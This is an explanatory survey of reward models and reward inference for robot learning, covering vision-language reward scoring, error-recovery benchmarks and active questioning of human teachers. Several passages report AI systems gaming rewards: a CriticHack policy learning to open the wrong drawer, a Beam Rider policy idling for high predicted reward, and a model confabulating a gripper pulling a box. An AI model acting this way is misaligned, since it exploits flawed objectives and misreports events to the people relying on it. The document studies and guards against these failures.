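In one video, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and set it down without touching a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models give high rewards. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land outside the plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. These models learned to recognise progress, and both robots seem to be making progress despite their mistakes.

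Part of the measured disagreement may arise because Tian and colleagues scored each attempt by adding up the rewards of all its frames. Suppose a successful attempt progresses evenly from 0.1 to 1.0 over ten frames, for a total of 5.5. A failed attempt that scores 0.3 and 0.5 in its first two frames and then stalls at 0.7 for the other eight totals 6.4, so it would rank higher even if every frame's score were right. A robot trained to maximise the same total would likewise get more reward for rushing and then stalling than for succeeding at a steady pace.

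The researchers then gave GVL examples of failures in its prompt. Written descriptions of the failures made little difference, but adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see. Accuracy on pouring and tool use improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for every frame. GVL generated these rewards itself by scoring each pair of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the evaluator's preference. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so it remains unclear whether failures at one task help a model judge another.

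Tian and colleagues also answer some objections to collecting failures. One is that cameras can't show force or touch, but people can recognise the failures in these videos without that information. Another is that it would be cheaper and safer to use the reward model's own uncertainty estimates. They reply that a model trained only on successes gives little basis for estimating how often it will mistake a failure for a success. Xu and Denil's results support this, since the several networks they trained for the walker were all unreliable in the same unfamiliar states.

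### Describing the scene before scoring it

Better prompting may reduce the need for recorded failures. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it for rewards for *unfolding* the shirt. The model wrote a short program that rewarded any change in pixels between consecutive frames. They attribute such answers to a tendency to accept a question's premise, in this case that the robot was doing what it had been told.

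Describe and Assess (D&A) separates describing a video from scoring it. The first step lists the objects in the scene, and the second describes what happens in the video without access to the instruction. The final step receives the description and the instruction but not the video. It describes what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then scores each frame against that.

The list of objects was essential. Memmel and colleagues tested each part on attempts from the Robometer study, measuring ranking with the Kendall score. A plain prompt scored 0.49, and asking for a description of success raised this to 0.56. Separating the description from the judgement lowered it to 0.46, because the description often left out objects that mattered. Adding the list raised it to 0.63.

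Because D&A needs no training, it can use the newest models. It scored 0.71 on this test with GPT-6 Astra and 0.73 with Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 0.65 for Robometer. Memmel and colleagues suspect that Gemini 4 Argon saw the test data in training, because it did equally well with a plain prompt. On the RoboReward benchmark, D&A with GPT-6 Astra had an average error of 0.63, and GPT-5.5 matched that with a plain prompt and its highest reasoning setting. Much of the recent improvement therefore comes from the underlying models.

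D&A also worked as a reward for a real robot. The starting policy, told to put the fruit in the bowl, kept picking up a toy ice cream cone and succeeded 10% of the time. After about 90 minutes of practice with D&A's scores, it succeeded every time. With TOPReward, which gave high rewards for the cone as well as the banana, the success rate was 5%.

A model can still make up an ending when the instruction is hidden from it. Lee and colleagues had asked Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 only to describe the failed drawer video in detail. It wrote that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled the box back, neither of which the video clearly showed. D&A's final step would have relied on this description, because it does not receive the video. Newer models may make up less, but their descriptions can still lack details the final step needs. Exact distances are hard to put into words, and a light touch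 between a lid and a bowl is easy to leave out. Scoring one attempt also took between 24 and 58 seconds with the four models Lee and colleagues timed.

### Mistakes in the middle of an attempt

A reward should also fall when a robot drops something and rise again when it recovers. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles. Annotators marked the frames in which something goes wrong, such as a dropped bottle or an empty grasp. In 263 of the recordings, the robot makes mistakes but eventually succeeds.

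During a mistake, the target for the reward model falls as fast as it had been rising. If progress reaches 0.60 at 0.02 per frame and the mistake lasts ten frames, the target falls to 0.40. It then rises linearly until the end of the current stage. This is more realistic than a label that only counts time, but the size of the drop depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes. In the earlier example, the cup's fall from the shelf undid three stages of work in a single frame, but the target would hardly move under this rule.

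The REMORA model outputs a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. This helps when two stages look alike. If a bottle in the gripper might be at 0.3 (not yet scanned) or 0.7 (already scanned), the average of 0.5 matches neither stage. REMORA instead uses the probability peak nearest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, this gave an average error of 0.033, compared with 0.060 for the median of the distribution.

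The best competing method, SARM, had an error of 0.035 on the same task and ordered the frames slightly more accurately, but its estimates fluctuated far more. Wang and colleagues have not yet trained a robot with these scores. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a model mistakes a failed attempt for a completed one.

### Which measures predict trouble

Value-order correlation, the usual check on frame order, gives a perfect score to a reward that only counts frames. Wang and colleagues point out that it can also penalise a model whose reward drops after a mistake. In the falling-cup example, a reward that exactly followed the share of completed stages would score only 0.55.

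Memmel and colleagues report this correlation next to the Kendall score for 54 attempts at 14 tasks, half of them failures.

| Reward model | Correlation with frame order | Ranking of attempts (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Robometer | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| D&A | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| RoboReward | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| TOPReward | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| GVL | 0.01 | 0.27 |

A very low correlation goes with poor ranking here. But among the three models above 0.9, the order is reversed, and the plain prompt scores highest on frame order but ranks attempts much worse than D&A.

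Ranking successes above failures is a better test, but a robot can still learn harmful behaviour from a reward that passes it. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a policy trained with Robometer's reward to open a drawer. Its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but it also learned to act on the wrong object. RoboReward 8B had the same effect, which also appeared on a physical robot.

The paper's explanation is that training favours any outcome that scores higher than the attempts it can replace. For example, suppose opening the right drawer scores 0.9, opening the wrong one scores 0.6, and moving nothing scores 0.1. Suppose too that training multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(2 × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

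| Outcome | Score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.9 | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.6 | 10% | 14% |
| Nothing moves | 0.1 | 70% | 36% |

The reward ranks the outcomes correctly and success more than doubles, so both of the usual checks would pass. But the robot also opens the wrong drawer more often than before, because that scores higher than doing nothing, which used to be its most common failure. In this simple case, longer training would eventually favour the right drawer, but it wouldn't correct the problem in scenes where a robot can't yet open the right drawer.

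Measuring success after training is still the most direct test of a reward, but someone also has to look at how the unsuccessful attempts fail. *CriticHack* provides an earlier warning, because its rule needs only attempts by the untrained policy. In the example, the average score before training is 0.31 and a wrong-drawer attempt scores 0.6, so that failure will become more common.

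## How a robot can find and correct errors in its inferred reward

A robot that keeps only its best guess at the reward cannot tell which weights the data support well. It can do better by keeping several candidates and their probabilities. In the two-path example, with β and w₁ both 1, eight trips round the laptop and two past it left a 5% probability that the laptop weight w₂ is 0, 55% that it is 2 and 40% that it is 4. The robot can ask the person a question whose answer depends on which candidate is right, and meanwhile avoid behaviour that scores very badly under even one plausible candidate.

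### Choosing a question

A common type of question is a comparison between two trajectories. The robot can pick the pair with the largest expected *information gain*:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w).

Here H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if the robot knew the weights, since people don't always pick the better option. Suppose the robot can also show a path E that stays well away from the laptop (closeness 0) but has length 4.

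| Predicted answer | If w₂ = 0 | If w₂ = 2 | If w₂ = 4 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B rather than A | 45% | 73% | 90% | 0.05 bits |
| E rather than A | 5% | 27% | 73% | 0.18 bits |

The second question is more than three times as informative. If the person chooses E, the probability that w₂ is 4 rises from 40% to 66%.

However, the answer may not change what the robot does, because path B has the highest reward of the three whether w₂ is 2 or 4. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore chooses questions to reduce the loss that the robot's policy could plausibly cause. In this scene, a robot that takes B risks losing only 0.2, and only if w₂ is 0, so it has little reason to ask anything.

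### Features the teacher neglected

Both rules can fail if the teacher cares about the laptop but was concentrating on keeping the cup level. The robot may then become confident that the laptop hardly matters, and see no need to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address this problem with Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which gives each feature its own rationality parameter:

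P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ(τ)).

The parameter βᵢ describes how reliably the demonstrations reflect feature i. Only the product βᵢwᵢ affects the probabilities. If the product is zero, the teacher may not care about the feature (wᵢ = 0) or may not have attended to it (βᵢ = 0). A teacher who is indifferent to the laptop takes path B 45% of the time, and so does one who cares about it a lot but forgets it while watching the cup. The robot cannot tell these two teachers apart by seeing more demonstrations of the same kind.

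ASQ looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If the cup's tilt hardly changes but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the teacher was probably controlling only the tilt. The researchers simulated teachers who attended to every possible subset of the features, which showed how much each feature varies when teachers attend to it and when they ignore it. The robot compares the variances it observed with these distributions to find the set of neglected features that best explains them. Four features give 16 possible sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as distance to a fork.

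High variance is only a clue, and low variance can also be misleading. If the laptop is always in a far corner, its distance from the cup may barely change, and ASQ could wrongly infer that the demonstrator was carefully controlling that distance.

The robot then names the feature, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from the combined data, it gives the named feature a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. It does the reverse for the other features. It uses the same reward weights for both sets of demonstrations.

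Suppose a teacher ignored the laptop on 20 trips, taking B on nine of them, and then took B on four of five trips after the robot's question. If the robot pools all 25 trips and fixes w₁ at 1, it infers a laptop weight of only 0.47. If it sets the low β to 0 and the high β to 1, it infers a length weight of 1.00 from the old trips alone and a laptop weight of 2.31 from the new trips alone. But this relies on the teacher having followed the request. If they continued to choose by length alone, taking B 45% of the time, the robot would infer a laptop weight of −0.33, as if they liked having the cup near the laptop.

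In simulation, ASQ generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features did. The exception was height above the table, where the reward was already good because trajectories that did well on the other three features often kept the cup low too.

### What the user study found

Merker and colleagues tested the questions with 12 people who guided a real arm by hand. Each person gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature the robot was uncertain about. They added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the correct reward changed for the trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest. A change of 1 would equal the full range of rewards in the test set.

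| Request | Weighted by feature? | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | No | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | No | −0.016 |
| Named feature | No | −0.017 |
| Named feature | Yes | +0.021 |

Naming the feature helped only in combination with the weighting. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The study therefore gives little evidence that the explanation made the demonstrations themselves more useful. The explanation's clearer benefit is that it gives the robot a reason to assume which feature the person was focusing on. Without an explanation, the robot can't tell which feature that was, and people who had only watched its plan often misidentified the problem.

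The explanation always named the right feature, so the study did not test how mistakes in ASQ's diagnosis would affect people. The participants also knew from the start that all four features mattered, so the study did not test whether a question can reveal that someone doesn't care about a feature. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations of it.

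The wording of the question about the laptop also caused trouble. Some people took it as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the cup closer than they had in the other conditions. Others kept the cup as far from the laptop as they could.

### Asking for a choice instead

A demonstration shows a whole movement, but asking for another puts the work back on a person who has already struggled to show everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions*, by Merker and colleagues, uses the same diagnosis to choose pairs of trajectories for the person to compare. The robot first summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a normal distribution over the feature weights. It then keeps the estimates for well-demonstrated features, discards those for neglected ones, and pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. This leaves most of the uncertainty in the neglected features,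 so choosing questions by information gain leads to pairs that differ in those features.

In simulation, this edited starting point gave a 13.0% better reward than the standard method after five questions and an 11.3% better reward after ten. However, if the robot flags a well-demonstrated feature by mistake, it discards a good estimate and has to learn it again from the answers.

In a study with 12 people, the edited starting point and a request to focus on the neglected feature each improved the reward after ten questions, and the two together worked best. In this study too, the robot was given the correct diagnosis, and a simulated teacher provided the initial demonstrations. The request made questions easier to answer, but one participant was unsure how much priority to give the neglected feature over the others. The robot faces a similar problem, because answers about the laptop alone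 don't show how to balance it against the person. In simulations with one neglected feature, rewards learned from answers focused on that feature improved at first and then got worse.

Comparisons are physically much easier than demonstrations. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, compared with 31.7 in the earlier study of hand-guided demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4, compared with 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance. But each answer provides at most one bit of information, and the person can choose only between the options offered.

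### Corrections and their timing

A person can also take hold of the moving arm and correct its path. Most methods treat the corrected path as a new demonstration, or as evidence that the person prefers it to the original plan. The timing of the correction may also carry information.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the timing of a correction helps a robot infer what the person wants. They collected 3,585 corrections from 120 people, who supervised an arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. They trained one model to predict when people would intervene, using seven measures of the robot's motion, and another to infer the intended hole. For corrections made before the robot had completed 90% of its path, adding timing to data on where the person grasped the arm and how they first moved it improved the estimate of the hole.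 When later corrections were included, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing never helped when the model was also given the point where the person let go, which was usually next to the hole.

A robot could therefore use the timing of a correction to respond before the correction is finished. But the study inferred a location rather than reward weights, and when people intervene also depends on what they expect of the robot. In an earlier study by the same group, people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. Corrections also require the person to be watching and within reach when the robot is about to make a mistake.

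### Acting cautiously in the meantime

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, consider a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and forgets that it might meet lava. The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the places they had in mind. Any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the written reward says nothing about lava. The robot therefore samples many rewards that fit the evidence and chooses the trajectory whose worst score is highest:

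maximise over τ: the minimum over sampled w of w·φ(τ).

Suppose a phone appears on the table for the first time, and the robot thinks the penalty for passing it is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5 (a negative penalty is a bonus). The direct path has length 1.0 and passes the phone, so it scores 4, −1 or −6. A detour of length 1.2 avoids the phone and always scores −1.2. The direct path scores better on average (−1), but its worst case (−6) is much worse than the detour's.

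The worst-case rule's choice depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. If the robot measures every path relative to the direct one, the direct path always scores 0, while the detour scores −5.2, −0.2 or 4.8. The rule now picks the direct path, although the scene has not changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and found that the average behaviour in the training environment worked best.

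In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This held even when the robot had no feature for lava and had to rely on 50 raw measurements. All methods did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types, because it could label lava as the target. Caution also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that the person would like, so the researchers expect follow-up questions to be essential.

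### Estimating how wrong the reward could be

A robot can decide when to stop asking questions by estimating how badly its current policy might perform. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sample candidate rewards using Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. For each candidate, they calculate how much worse the robot's policy scores than the best policy for that reward. They use a high percentile of these losses, such as the 95th, as the bound, with a small allowance for the limited number of samples. In the two-path example, a robot that always takes A loses 0, 1.0 or 2.2, depending on the laptop weight. The largest loss has a probability of 40%, so the 95% bound is 2.2.

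*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses such a bound as a stopping rule. The robot keeps requesting demonstrations until the bound falls below a limit the user sets. In simulation, requesting demonstrations in the situations with the highest bounds cut the number needed by about 13%. In a study with 11 people, who chose their own demonstrations, the rule needed demonstrations in 22% to 25% of the possible situations. Two simpler rules, one of which stops once the policy no longer changes, needed them in 45% to 69%.

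*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) speeds up Bayesian inference by combining demonstrations with preferences, which avoids the slow step of planning for every candidate reward. Someone ranks 12 demonstrations, which gives 66 comparisons, and the method checks how well each candidate reward explains those comparisons. It produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, while the standard method took more than ten hours to produce one. Ranking works well with flawed demonstrations, but the standard method did better on small problems with more than five optimal demonstrations.

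The bounds can reveal when a policy exploits a learned reward. In the game *Beam Rider*, a policy that did nothing survived for nearly 100,000 steps. Its average predicted reward was 102.5, the highest of the five policies tested, but its true score was 0. Its lower bound, which 95% of the candidate rewards exceeded, was −1,557.1, while the best of the other policies had an average of 57.6 and a lower bound of 31.5.

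In *Breakout*, the bound was too conservative for an excellent policy. No demonstration had scored above 32, so the candidate reward functions disagreed about how good it was to score much higher.

| Policy | True score | Lower bound at first | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained agent | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

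A robot that used the first set of bounds to choose a policy would have picked the partly trained agent and scored about 90% lower than the best policy. Brown and colleagues then added one recording of the excellent policy, ranked above the demonstrations, and one of the idle policy, ranked below them. With these two rankings, the bounds ordered the policies correctly.

### Errors that questions cannot reveal

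All these methods consider only rewards that the robot can represent. If none of the robot's measurements reflect a visitor at the table, no candidate reward can penalise passing close to the visitor, so the robot has no reason to ask about them or keep away. The language model that filters features for ASQ can cause the same problem. If it removes the marker from the list, the robot will never ask about the marker, even if the marker is leaking onto someone's papers.

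The robot also interprets every answer using its model of the person. Brown and Niekum tested their bounds on simulated teachers who acted at random 20% of the time. With a rationality parameter of 50, which assumes nearly perfect choices, the bounds were often lower than the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable bounds, but a robot doesn't know in advance which value fits its teacher.

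More questions can make the robot more confident in a wrong answer. For example, a teacher who overestimates path A's distance from the laptop may make the same mistake when comparing A and B. After a thousand such comparisons, a robot that doesn't account for the error would be almost certain that the laptop weight is 2.64, when the correct weight is 5.29.
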